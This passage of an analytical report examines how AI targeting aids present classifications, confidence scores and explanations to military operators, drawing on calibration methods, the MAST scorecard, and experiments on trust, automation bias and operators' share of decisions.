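The demonstrator records how users respond, but Osswald and colleagues present it as a basis for discussion and report no results. Its synthetic video comes from a system that Airbus uses to train pilots. According to minutes of an October 2021 meeting (FCAS Forum, 2021), the German air force confirmed that recognising the target in this scenario without AI would be hopeless. If so, the operator can't fully check the software by eye and depends heavily on the other information on the screen.

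### How the heatmap works

The recognition software is a "black box". The demonstrator's builders could see its inputs and outputs but not how it reached an answer, so they used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a method that needs only inputs and outputs.

LIME first divides the image into patches, for example the cannon, the radar, the driver's cab and the trees behind. It makes many copies of the image, each with a different random selection of patches blanked out, and runs the classifier on every copy. If the score drops whenever the radar is missing, the radar matters. LIME then fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each visible patch. It chooses the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

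$$\sum_k \pi_k\Bigl(f(x_k)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_{ki}\Bigr)^2$$

Here f(x_k) is the classifier's score for copy k, and z_ki is 1 if patch i is visible in that copy and 0 if not. The factor π_k gives more influence to copies that closely resemble the original. Suppose w_0 is 0.25 and the weights are 0.30 for the cannon, 0.25 for the radar, 0.05 for the cab and −0.02 for the trees. Together, w_0 and the weights add up to 0.83, the score for the whole picture. Without the radar, the predicted score is 0.58. The heatmap would show the cannon and radar in strong colours and the rest in faint ones.

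HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a sensor manufacturer and a research institute, gives an example of how this could help. Software on a submarine can't classify a boat seen through the periscope as military or civilian. The screen warns the user that the software needs help and shows a separate heatmap for each label. The "military" heatmap highlights a harpoon. A sailor can see that this is a fishing boat and that the software has mistaken its harpoon for a sign of a warship.

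The sailor could correct the software because a harpoon is easy to recognise. A heatmap is less useful when the software uses the right part of the image but misidentifies the object. If it classifies a drainpipe on a lorry as a cannon, the heatmap highlights the pipe, and an operator watching grainy video may take that as confirmation. The heatmap also cannot show why a radar belongs to an SA-22 and not to some other vehicle.

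LIME's simple formula only approximates the classifier near one image. Running LIME again with different random copies of the image can produce a somewhat different map, and a truck with grey squares over it may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. LIME also has to run the classifier many more times, which takes time. The demonstrator loads its heatmaps from a server to accompany a prepared video, so it does not show whether an aircraft under fire could produce them quickly enough.

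### What should 80 percent mean?

The experts who saw the demonstrator in Berlin in October 2021 disagreed about the percentages. According to the minutes of the FCAS Forum, 80 percent seemed high to some observers and low to others, and such numbers will cause "discussions and irritations". One question was whether rules of engagement, a force's orders on when its members may use weapons, should set a figure.

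The legal argument was that they never will. The law requires evidence, and the person who acts is legally responsible, has to be sure of the target, and must decide whether 70 or 80 percent is enough. The operator's side replied that people have always acted on probabilities. Even without AI, a pilot can't be certain in fog, or under stress with seconds to react.

Both arguments can be right, because the percentage on the screen covers only the type of vehicle. The operator must also consider who is standing next to it and what the attack would achieve. The minutes record a concession that the AI helps only with classification, and that telling military from civilian targets is harder. Under the threshold formula, the evidence the operator needs depends on the harm a mistake would do, so a percentage high enough for a truck in a desert would be too low for a truck beside a school.

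A supplier could also meet a fixed requirement of, say, 80 percent by rescaling the software's scores so that more detections passed, without making the software any better at recognising trucks. Even without an official figure, the software shows only detections above a score that an engineer chose, and the rules of engagement don't govern that choice.

Participants wanted operators to learn in depth, before a mission, what the percentages mean. Someone also suggested a different kind of number, the share of users who gave a particular answer (such as "90% of the users"). That would be easy to understand but risky, because if earlier users had followed the software, their agreement would make its mistakes look well supported.

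### Calibrated scores

For training to work, the percentage must have a definite meaning. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that, for example, 83 percent of the detections scored at 83 percent are correct. If the demonstrator's four scores were calibrated, an operator who confirmed all four detections could expect 2.8 of them to be SA-22s and 1.2 to be something else. If the errors were also independent, the chance that all four were SA-22s would be 23 percent.

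Many scores look like probabilities without being calibrated. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) describes Facewise, a simulated aid for airport security that compares a traveller's face with an identity photo. Facewise measures how much the two faces differ, rescales the gap between that measurement and a preset threshold, and converts the result into a percentage using the normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation becomes 84 percent. Whether Facewise is right in 84 percent of such cases depends on how well the normal distribution fits its errors, and only testing can show that.

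Testers commonly summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They sort n cases into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

M is the number of groups and |B_m| the number of cases in group m. Acc is the share of correct answers in the group, and conf is its average score. In an invented test with 200 detections, the sum looks like this:

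| Average score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 10 points | 0.050 |
| 83% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 8 points | 0.024 |
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 95% | 0 points | 0 |
| All | 200 | 135 | 67.5% | | 0.074 |

On average, the scores miss the actual success rate by 7.4 percentage points. An operator would learn more from the separate rows, which show that she can take a score of 95 percent at face value but should read 83 percent as about 75 percent.

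Small tests make these figures uncertain. With only 60 detections in the middle group, chance alone could easily move the share of correct answers by five points. Testers would need about 350 detections at that score to reduce the typical random error to two points. The SA-22 is rare, so there may not be enough real footage for that many detections, and simulated footage would not test the software on real trucks.

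A force has to test a program's sensitivity as well as its calibration, because a program with a low calibration error may still not be useful. In a valley where 40 percent of vehicles are hostile, a program that gave every vehicle a score of 40 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish hostile vehicles from the rest.

### Why a score fails in new conditions

Calibration describes how software performed on one set of cases. Suppose engineers calibrated the truck software where 40 percent of vehicles were hostile, and the operator now works in the quiet valley where 5 percent are. If the software sees vehicles as well as before, she can correct the score by multiplying its odds by the change in the odds of meeting a hostile vehicle:

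$$\frac{0.87}{0.13}\times\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.40/0.60}\approx 0.53$$

Odds of 0.53 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 35 percent, so the truck is probably harmless, even though the picture and its score of 0.87 are the same. No operator should have to do this calculation in 45 seconds, but software could do it for her if intelligence staff estimated how common hostile vehicles are. Her screen would have to show that estimate too, because the result depends heavily on it.

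No such formula helps when the vehicles or the view of them change, for example through fog or the clever camouflage that FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) mentions. Only new tests can show how often the software is wrong under the changed conditions. Many classifiers also divide a total score of 100 percent among the types on their list. If a fire engine is not on the list, such a program still has to label it as one of the listed types, and may give that label a high score.

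*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) cites a draft principle from the US standards institute NIST that a system should operate only in conditions for which its designers built it, or when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The second condition is weak protection because the confidence score itself becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and the "confidently wrong" Air Force program would have met it. Someone needs to check the conditions separately, for instance by comparing the weather, terrain and camera with a list of those for which testers have measured the software's errors.

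### What a standard record could contain

Together, these sources support a record of seven items for each detection. The table shows this record for the truck, with invented details where the case so far has none.

| Item | Entry for the truck | Support for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Suspect: military pickup | Identity categories in the standard from the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
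| Alternatives | Civilian pickup | ODNI requires plausible alternatives; HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB show a heatmap for each label |
| Confidence | 87% in tests, about 35% in this valley | ODNI requires the likelihood and the grounds for it |
| Source | One drone camera; no second source | ODNI on source quality; letter-and-number grades from the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Age of data | Label made from images six minutes old | ODNI on age of information; date-and-time field from the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
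| Not checked | Intercepted signals; list of aid convoys | ODNI on gaps in knowledge; signals line on the FCAS Forum screen |
| Known limits | No tests in fog or on trucks with canvas roofs | Blasch and colleagues on conditions of use; FCAS Forum on weather and surroundings |

The age of the data matters more here than the operator might guess. The footage took almost six minutes to pass through headquarters, so the label describes the truck as it was before that delay. If men with rifles have since got out and a family has got in, she cannot tell from her screen.

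The list of what nobody has checked is the easiest item to leave out, because a check that didn't happen produces no data. Designers would have to give the software a list of expected checks and have it report any that are missing. Otherwise, a vehicle that passed four checks looks the same as one that had none. For the same reason, an empty field should read "not known", as the grades F and 6 do.

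Seven entries may be too many for 45 seconds. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI add complexity, which can weaken human control. Under the symbol standard, designers should show only essential text. The camp-protection system in HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's paper first shows a short warning, which an officer can click for details. For the truck, the first view might show the classification, the corrected probability, the age of the images and the missing checks. The other three entries could appear after a click, since they change less from one vehicle to the next and the operator could learn most of them before her shift.

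Some matters don't belong in a fixed field. The demonstrator's screen had a line for the rules of engagement. A line that reminds the operator which rules apply is harmless, but a tick beside it would suggest that the software had determined whether she may attack, when it only classifies.

### A scorecard for decision aids

A force can use a checklist called the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) to find out which products supply such information. A group of American officials and private experts developed it in 2019 by turning the nine standards that ODNI uses to judge human analysts into questions about software. Blasch and colleagues score tools on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). They demonstrate the method on three existing tools, including ACT, which links chat messages to moving objects in video, and WATCHMAN, which searches and connects documents and images from many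 sources.

| Criterion | Question about the software | ACT | WATCHMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Can users see which data and methods a result rests on? | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Does it show how uncertain a result is, and why? | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | Does it separate results from the underlying data? | 1 | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | Does it offer other plausible results? | 0 | 3 |
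| Customer relevance | Does it give users what their task needs? | 2 | 3 |
| Logical argumentation | Can users follow how it reached a result? | 2 | 3 |
| Consistency | Does it explain changes from earlier results? | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | Are its judgements as accurate as the data allow? | 3 | 2 |
| Visualization | Do its graphics make the result clearer? | 2 | 3 |

Blasch and colleagues see no problem with ACT's zero for alternatives, because its users work in real time and have little opportunity to weigh options. They leave it to users to decide what level is acceptable. For a targeting aid, a zero there would be serious, since an operator who sees only "hostile" can't tell that "farmer" scored almost as high. Adding up the scores would hide this, because another tool could match ACT's total of 17 out of 27 while failing on uncertainty instead. The ratings are only illustrative, and Blasch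 and colleagues based them on earlier reports of how people had used the tools.

Salehi and colleagues made the criteria more concrete by designing a good and a poor version of Facewise for each one. The good version shows a certainty score, an explanation of how the software calculates it and a warning when certainty is low, whereas the poor version shows only "same" or "different". When they tested the checklist, users trusted the better-rated versions more, but these versions did not necessarily lead to better performance.

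On the accuracy criterion, the two versions differ only in how much they disclose about their accuracy. The good version displays its certainty score and its performance on training data, and the poor one hides them. This is a weakness in the criterion, because software that reports a high error rate could outscore a more accurate program that reports nothing. An army that used MAST to choose a targeting aid would still have to measure the errors itself, on the kind of terrain where its operators will work.

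## Does standardised information lead to better decisions?

The seven-item record for the truck is based on the assumption that an operator who always gets the same items in the same form will decide better. Most of the relevant experiments instead tested whether people decide better when a machine gives them more information or explains its answers. These results bear on standardisation only indirectly, because a screen can show very little in a fixed form or a great deal in a form that changes each time.

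### The case for a fixed form

After the radio call, the operator has five of her 45 seconds left. If she needs all five to find the age of the picture on an unfamiliar screen, but only one on a familiar screen, the layout determines whether she has time to use that information.

Fixed wording helps a commander who may have to choose between targets reported by two brigades, because the targets can be compared only if both brigades mean the same thing by "hostile". An army can also move operators between units without training them on a new screen. After a mistake, investigators can see what the screen showed. With thousands of records in the same form, they might find, for example, that mistakes are most common when the information on the screen is more than five minutes old.

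To test these claims directly, researchers would show two groups the same facts about the same vehicles, one group in a fixed layout and the other in a varying layout. They would compare speed and errors, then move both groups to a second decision aid to see whether the training carried over. The experiments with West Point cadets, Israeli personnel and Australian trainees did not do this, so they leave the claims about faster reading, transferable training and better investigations untested in a military setting.

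### What the scorecard experiments found

Salehi and colleagues tested whether people trust tools more and work better with them when the tools score well on MAST, the checklist based on American intelligence standards. In their first experiment, 146 US airport security officers used Facewise to judge 80 pairs of photos, half of them difficult, such as siblings. The officers gave their own answer before seeing the software's. Half the officers used a version with a confidence score, a check of the document's expiry date and a page of details, and the rest used a version without these features.

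In the second experiment, 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security used READIT, a simulated tool that summarises and sorts documents. They had about an hour to work out what lay behind a terrorist threat to a fictional city and write a 250-word report, which researchers scored against the right answer. The fuller version of READIT had more charts and let the analysts open the original documents.

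| | Facewise, fuller | Facewise, sparer | READIT, fuller | READIT, sparer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' MAST rating (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Trust in the tool's purpose (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.8 | Report score 3.3 |
| Average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 274 seconds | 214 seconds |

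Officers reported significantly more general trust in the fuller version of Facewise and took significantly longer to use it. For READIT, the only trust measure that differed significantly was trust in the tool's purpose. Neither experiment showed a significant change in performance. The Facewise result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because its margin of error runs from about half a percentage point worse to four and a half points better. But the software alone was right on about 60 percent of the difficult pairs and more than 95 percent of the easy ones, or roughly 78 percent overall, so officers with either version did no better than if they had accepted every answer it gave.

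The READIT experiment had only 11 analysts using one version and 12 using the other, so it could have detected only a very large effect on the reports. Salehi and colleagues suspect that some analysts misread one of the extra charts. The analysts had to find something abnormal, and some may have thought the size of a bubble showed how important a topic was, when it showed how normal the topic was. Salehi and colleagues did not measure whether users' trust matched the tools' reliability.

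The ratings also give reason to doubt that a common form makes reports comparable. When officers answered the same nine questions about the same version of Facewise, their ratings had a standard deviation of almost six points, slightly more than the average gap between the two versions. If the ratings are normally distributed, one officer's rating of the sparer version would be higher than another's rating of the fuller one about a quarter of the time. To produce comparable reports, brigades that fill in the same form would also have to learn to apply it in the same way.

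*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the same research group designed READIT. Their method is to decide what the tool should do and which MAST scores it should reach, then test mock-ups and working prototypes on users. For the first version, 43 people recruited online watched a presentation of a mock-up but could not try it. The 17 who saw the fuller design trusted it more than the 26 who saw the sparer one, and rated it higher on eight of the nine criteria. But feedback from pilot participants and the project's stakeholders suggested that this design could not become a credible prototype for real analysts, and the team replaced it.

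The 23 analysts tested the replacement, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence about them. The papers also differ on the delay. Cohen, Kim and colleagues report that the fuller version took analysts ten minutes longer on average, but the table shows a difference of only 60 seconds in response times, which was not statistically significant.

### What extra detail costs in time

An older experiment, reported in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), measured the trade-off between detail and speed in a simulated reconnaissance mission. The analysis covered 196 people, who each searched 45 buildings for gunmen with a robot's help. Before entering a building, participants chose light armour, which let them search it in 3 seconds, or heavy armour, which took 7. Participants in light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. Half of the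 buildings contained gunmen. The robot was right 70 percent of the time, but nobody told the participants this.

In one mission, the robot reported only whether it had found gunmen and which armour to wear. In another, it added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and in a third it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building. People made the best choices when they had the images, but they also took the longest to decide.

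The images helped partly because the robot's recommendation alone was weak evidence. After the robot reported a safe building, there was still a 30 percent chance of gunmen, so the average time for light armour was 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who knew the robot's error rate and had no other evidence should have worn heavy armour every time. Light armour made sense only if further evidence, such as a clear set of images, reduced the chance of gunmen to below 20 percent. With a more reliable robot, the images might not have been worth the delay.

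Akash and colleagues then built software that varied how much the robot showed. It treated the person's trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low, and estimated them from whether the person accepted the robot's advice and how fast they answered. It then chose the display with the best expected total of

$$R=\zeta R_T+(1-\zeta)R_W$$

R_T is the time lost to searches and injuries, and R_W is the time taken to answer, both counted as negative. The weight ζ sets how much a good choice matters compared with a fast one. With ζ at 0.5, the software never showed the images. With ζ at 0.95, it showed them when the person probably trusted the robot highly, to encourage a check. In tests with another 197 people, the results fell between those for the displays with the least and the most information. Designers could choose how to balance good choices against fast ones, but they could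 not remove the trade-off.

"Trust" in this model is almost the same as compliance. People in the high-trust state accept advice 98 percent of the time and those in the low-trust state almost never do, so after a single acceptance the software calculates a probability of high trust above 99 percent. A cautious person who always wore heavy armour would appear to trust the robot when it reported gunmen and distrust it when it didn't.

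A display that changes from case to case also conflicts with a fixed form. If the images appear for one building and not for the next, the operator can't tell whether the robot has none or the software has hidden them. Designers could avoid this by keeping every item in its place and varying only which items open automatically.

### Confidence scores and explanations in recent experiments

The kind of information that helps seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people picture puzzles with a missing panel. The participants were right 37 percent of the time working alone and 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer. Also seeing the AI's explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49 percent.

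Cohen, Feng and colleagues then gave picture puzzles to 100 other people and verbal logic questions to 80, with 20 people receiving each type of help. The AI answered six out of ten questions correctly.

| | Picture puzzles | Verbal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI's written explanation | 57% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy with a probability for every possible answer | 60.5% | 47% |
| Wrong AI answers corrected, with explanation | 16% | 47.5% |
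| Wrong AI answers corrected, with probabilities | 37.5% | 35% |

Written explanations produced clearly higher accuracy than probabilities did for verbal logic, but the differences between types of help were not statistically significant for the picture puzzles. If an armed force made written explanations standard because they helped analysts read intelligence reports, it could not assume that they would also help an operator check a picture of a truck.

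The content of an explanation may matter more than its length. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 percent. In the same experiment, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explanations did not affect their confidence. For the truck, these results favour an entry the operator can check, such as "gun mount visible behind the cab", over a fluent paragraph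 about why the software chose its label.

Explanations can also increase a person's trust in an AI when both are wrong. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a pilot study for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians without medical training to rank casualties for treatment. Participants trusted the AI more when its choice matched theirs, and explanations increased trust most in those cases. If the operator and the software both mistake a farm truck for a military one, an explanation could make her more certain that she is right.

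*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti therefore recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the answer themselves. Their review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so it gives an incomplete picture of how often explanations help.

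Accuracy can also improve without a fall in automation bias. *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, by Vered, Livni and colleagues, found that explanations sped up the work and often improved accuracy in a game and a simulated radiology task, but did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. A force that measured only average accuracy could miss a rise in how many wrong recommendations operators accept.

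### Explanations for engineers or for operators?

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that explanations help the people who build and repair military AI much more than those who use it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, reaches this conclusion in five steps:

1. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, or AI simple enough to understand anyway. Their users need to know when the weapon will work, but not necessarily why.
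2. If a weapon attacks without human oversight, nobody reads its explanations during the attack. An explanation written beforehand would be either too long to use or incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything the weapon will meet.
3. If a person does oversee the system, a short explanation may mislead and a full one may take too long to read or require an engineer's training. In one example, two heatmaps looked almost identical, although one explained why a picture showed a husky and the other why it showed a flute.
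4. Safe use depends on a person who can predict when the system will fail, and that ability comes from long experience with it. Wood can distinguish six ways in which the family dog sniffs, but a stranger with a written description of each probably could not.
5. Explanations may lead armed forces to neglect this experience. Commanders might assume that one course prepares operators for every system, or treat explainability as a box to tick.

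The evidence for the third step is mixed. The picture puzzles support it, but the verbal questions do not, and in *Black Box Warfare* explanations led Israeli personnel to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. The fourth step depends on feedback. A dog handler sees at once whether the dog was right, but an operator may not learn what her shells hit until days later, if at all. Engineers can also change the software overnight, and a year's experience of its old faults may then mislead her. The fifth step is a prediction about how organisations behave, and Wood gives no example of it.

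Still, the warning about training applies to standard screens as well as to explanations. An operator who has changed units can find the confidence score on a familiar layout, but the layout doesn't show her that the new unit's software confuses water tankers with fuel trucks. Her training would have to cover both the common screen and the faults of each program.

Wood's argument doesn't apply to much of the truck record, because the age of a picture and a missing check are facts about the case and don't explain the software's reasoning. Even an experienced handler would need them. Chiou and Lee raise a broader objection in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO meeting. They argue that information alone won't make human-machine teams succeed, and that too much of it can tire people until they hand the work and their sense of responsibility to the machine. They want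 systems to report their limits when those limits matter, not only in the software's documentation.

### When every screen has the same form

A fixed form has no field for something its designers never thought of. Suppose the drone's pilot notices a mattress and a pram on the back of the truck. If the standard record has no place for such remarks, the operator receives "suspect, 35 percent" and never learns what the pilot saw. The record's field for missing checks would not help, because it covers only checks that someone expected. The operator would need the record to include a free-text field, but these fields take time to fill in, and investigators would find their contents harder to compare.

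Operators may also stop reading a screen that almost always looks the same. If a box has shown "aid convoys: checked" five hundred times in a row, the operator may not notice when it changes to "not checked". Designers could turn the box bright yellow when a check is missing. They should still show the word "checked" in every other case, since an empty box is ambiguous.

A shared layout can also cause many people to make the same mistake. Suppose two officers check each target, and each misses an outdated picture in 5 percent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in one case in 400. If they miss it because a long label covers the date, they will miss it in the same cases, so both will be wrong in one case in 20. However, investigators are more likely to notice a fault that affects everyone, and engineers can correct it on every screen at once. An army with ten different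 layouts might have ten rarer faults that nobody finds.

Tailoring screens to people's roles would address some of these objections. The operator could see the four most urgent items, her commander could see the number of undecided cases, and the engineers could see the explanations, which Wood considers more useful to engineers than to operators. Shared items would have to mean the same thing on every screen. Otherwise, the operator and her commander could discuss "87 percent" over the radio while one meant the raw score and the other meant the corrected probability.

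A force can look for shared faults by testing a new layout on likely users before release, as in the *PADTHAI-MM* method. Cohen, Kim and colleagues encourage designers to measure a layout's effect on decisions as well as its ratings. For a targeting aid, researchers could randomly assign operators to the old or new layout and include wrong labels, old pictures and missing checks in the test. If operators accepted 10 percent of wrong labels with the old layout and 5 percent with the new one, researchers would need about 430 wrong labels per layout to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 20 wrong labels per operator, each layout would need at least 22 operators, and probably more, because some people make many more mistakes than others.

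A test of this size is feasible for a major redesign but too slow for an urgent correction in wartime. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) argues that armed forces should attend to human agency from before a system is developed through to reviews after its use. A force that released a correction early could apply this by comparing operators' decisions before and after the change, and restoring the old layout if operators began to accept more wrong labels.

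## How much of the decision is still the human's?

An operator with a clear display and final authority over a decision can still do little more than pass on the software's answer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring the operator's causal responsibility, meaning their own share of the action, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent.

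### Measuring the human share

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a colleague tries to guess whether the operator will attack the next vehicle. If she attacks half of all vehicles and the colleague has no other clue, the guess is a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty in one fair yes-or-no question. If she attacks 95 vehicles in every hundred, the colleague will nearly always guess correctly, and the entropy is only 0.29 bits. If she attacks every vehicle, it is zero. The general formula is

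$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

where X is her action and p(x) is how often she takes each option.

Now the colleague may look at the machine's output, Y, before guessing. The uncertainty that remains is H(X|Y). If she always does what the machine recommends, none remains. If the output gives no clue to her choice, all of it remains. Her share of the decision is the fraction that remains:

$$\text{Resp}=\frac{H(X|Y)}{H(X)}=\frac{H(X,Y)-H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

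H(X,Y) is the combined uncertainty about the operator's action and the machine's output. The second form is convenient because anyone with a log of the decisions can calculate it by counting four kinds of case. Suppose the machine flags half of 1,000 vehicles, and the operator agrees with it 95 percent of the time both when it flags a vehicle and when it doesn't.

| | She attacks | She does not attack |
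|---|---|---|
| Machine flags the vehicle | 475 | 25 |
| Machine does not flag it | 25 | 475 |

H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit and H(X,Y) is 1.29 bits, so her share of the decision is about 29 percent. If she agreed 99 percent of the time, it would be about 8 percent. Her share is larger than the rate of disagreement because the colleague cannot tell in advance which flags she will overrule, so every case is a little uncertain.

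Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon that finds, classifies and engages targets while a person decides whether to allow each attack. They assumed the person knows how good the machine is and combines its output with her own evidence optimally. Her share then depends mainly on how her sensitivity (d') compares with the machine's. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, her share is below 20 percent, and at three times hers it is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40 to 60 percent when both are good and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor.

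The operator's share also depends on her values. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, and her share is less than 10 percent as long as both use similar thresholds. When the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, her share rises to 40 or 50 percent. The best argument from the model for keeping a person in targeting decisions is that an operator who considers a farmer's death a far greater loss than the engineers assumed has good reason to overrule the machine, even if it recognises trucks better than she does.

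Douer and Meyer also found that a person in the loop, who must approve each action, and a person on the loop, who can veto it, can have the same share of the decision. Their formula depends on what she chose, not on whether she had to press a button to choose it. This result holds only if she always has time to choose, because the model does not include time. If she never gets to a vehicle, the system's proposed action goes ahead when she has a veto but not when it needs her approval.

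### Predicted and measured shares

In their 2019 experiments, Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with what people did in the simulated factory inspection. Sixty students took part in the first experiment. Half saw items that were fairly easy to tell apart, which gave them a d' of 2.3, and half saw harder ones, which gave them a d' of 1. Each student judged 100 items with a strong aid (d' of 2.3) and 100 with a weak one (d' of 1).

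| Student | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible d' together | Measured d' together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students in the second row departed furthest from the model. By its formulas, a weak judge with the strong aid should have followed the aid in about 98 percent of cases, but these students kept nearly half of the decision for themselves. They reached a d' of 2.0 with the aid's help, while the aid alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to copy it every time.

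Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. The students could see that the strong aid was better than the weak one. But the weak judges, whose sensitivity was less than half that of the strong judges, rated their own ability at 4.5 out of 7, not far below the strong judges' 5.3. An army that required a minimum human share in the decision would have rewarded them for this mistake.

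The second experiment tested the prediction about thresholds on 30 other students, all of them weak judges. They used two equally sensitive aids, with a d' of 2.3. For the aid with the same threshold as before, the predicted human share was again 12 percent, and the measured share was 43 percent. The other aid had such a low threshold that it caught 99.6 percent of defective items but also flagged 65 percent of good ones. Its predicted human share was 73 percent, and the measured share was 85 percent.

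The students were right to doubt the second aid's flags, only about half of which were correct. But when it did not flag an item, it was right 99 percent of the time, and they still overruled it far too often. Their d' with this aid was 1.0, the same as without any aid, compared with 2.0 with the first. An engineer who lowers a targeting program's threshold to miss nothing may therefore hand much of the decision back to the operator, and get worse decisions.

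Predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six group averages in the two experiments. This shows that groups with higher predicted shares tended to have higher measured shares, but a correlation can be that high even when one prediction is wrong by 34 percentage points. The students were also judging rectangles, with up to 30 seconds for each and feedback after every answer, which few targeting staffs get. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), another demonstration of the model, describes itself as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

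### Trust, time and information in one calculation

Douer and Meyer did not vary the time available or the source of the person's evidence. Their formulas can include both, along with trust, but nobody has tested the following inferences from the model. Trust determines how much weight the operator gives the machine, time determines how well she can judge a vehicle herself, and the source of her evidence determines whether she knows anything that the machine does not.

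The analyst in the earlier calculation had a d' of 2.3 with five minutes and 1.0 with 57 seconds. If she works with a strong aid and trusts it exactly as much as is warranted, the shorter time cuts her share of the decision from 47 to 12 percent, though her authority and the software stay the same. The table shows other combinations, using the factory task's points and its 40 percent rate of real targets. The aid alone is right 87 percent of the time.

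| Time | Her own evidence | Weight she gives the aid | Her share | Vehicles judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Independent | What it deserves | 47% | 93% |
| 57 seconds | Independent | What it deserves | 12% | 88% |
| 57 seconds | Independent | About half of that | 47% | 86% |
| 57 seconds | Independent | None | 94% | 69% |
| Either | Independent | She always follows it | 0% | 87% |
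| Either | Nothing the machine lacks | What it deserves | 0% | 87% |

The first and third rows have the same human share, so a log could show the same figure for both. In one, the operator has had time to look and does six points better than the machine would alone. In the other, she has had only a glance, overrates what she saw, and does slightly worse than the machine would alone.

Each factor also helps little without the others. Four more minutes don't help an operator who always follows the aid, or one who can only look at the picture the machine has already analysed. A second source is useless if it answers too late. This is why the forty-second radio call matters so much in the truck case. If the operator learned as much from the answer as the analyst would have learned from four more minutes of independent looking, her share would go from 12 back to 47 percent and she would catch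 many more of the software's mistakes. If the call took three minutes, she would be back in the second row at best.

The table's figures are a best case because she and the software watch the same grainy video. Any mistakes they both make reduce her share of the decision and her usefulness below what the table suggests.

*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses enhancing the brainpower of pilots who supervise armed drones so that they can keep up with the AI's outputs. It warns against doing this.

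### What the share cannot tell

An operator can have a large share of the decision and still judge badly. If she tossed a coin for every vehicle, her share would be 100 percent, because the machine's output would not help predict her decisions.

Changing one's mind is not a sign of careful thought either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human as adviser. The cadets then used a five-step scale to choose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would mean about six million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers about four million. The adviser first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, and 30 cadets changed their answer. The robot was as persuasive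 as the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again.

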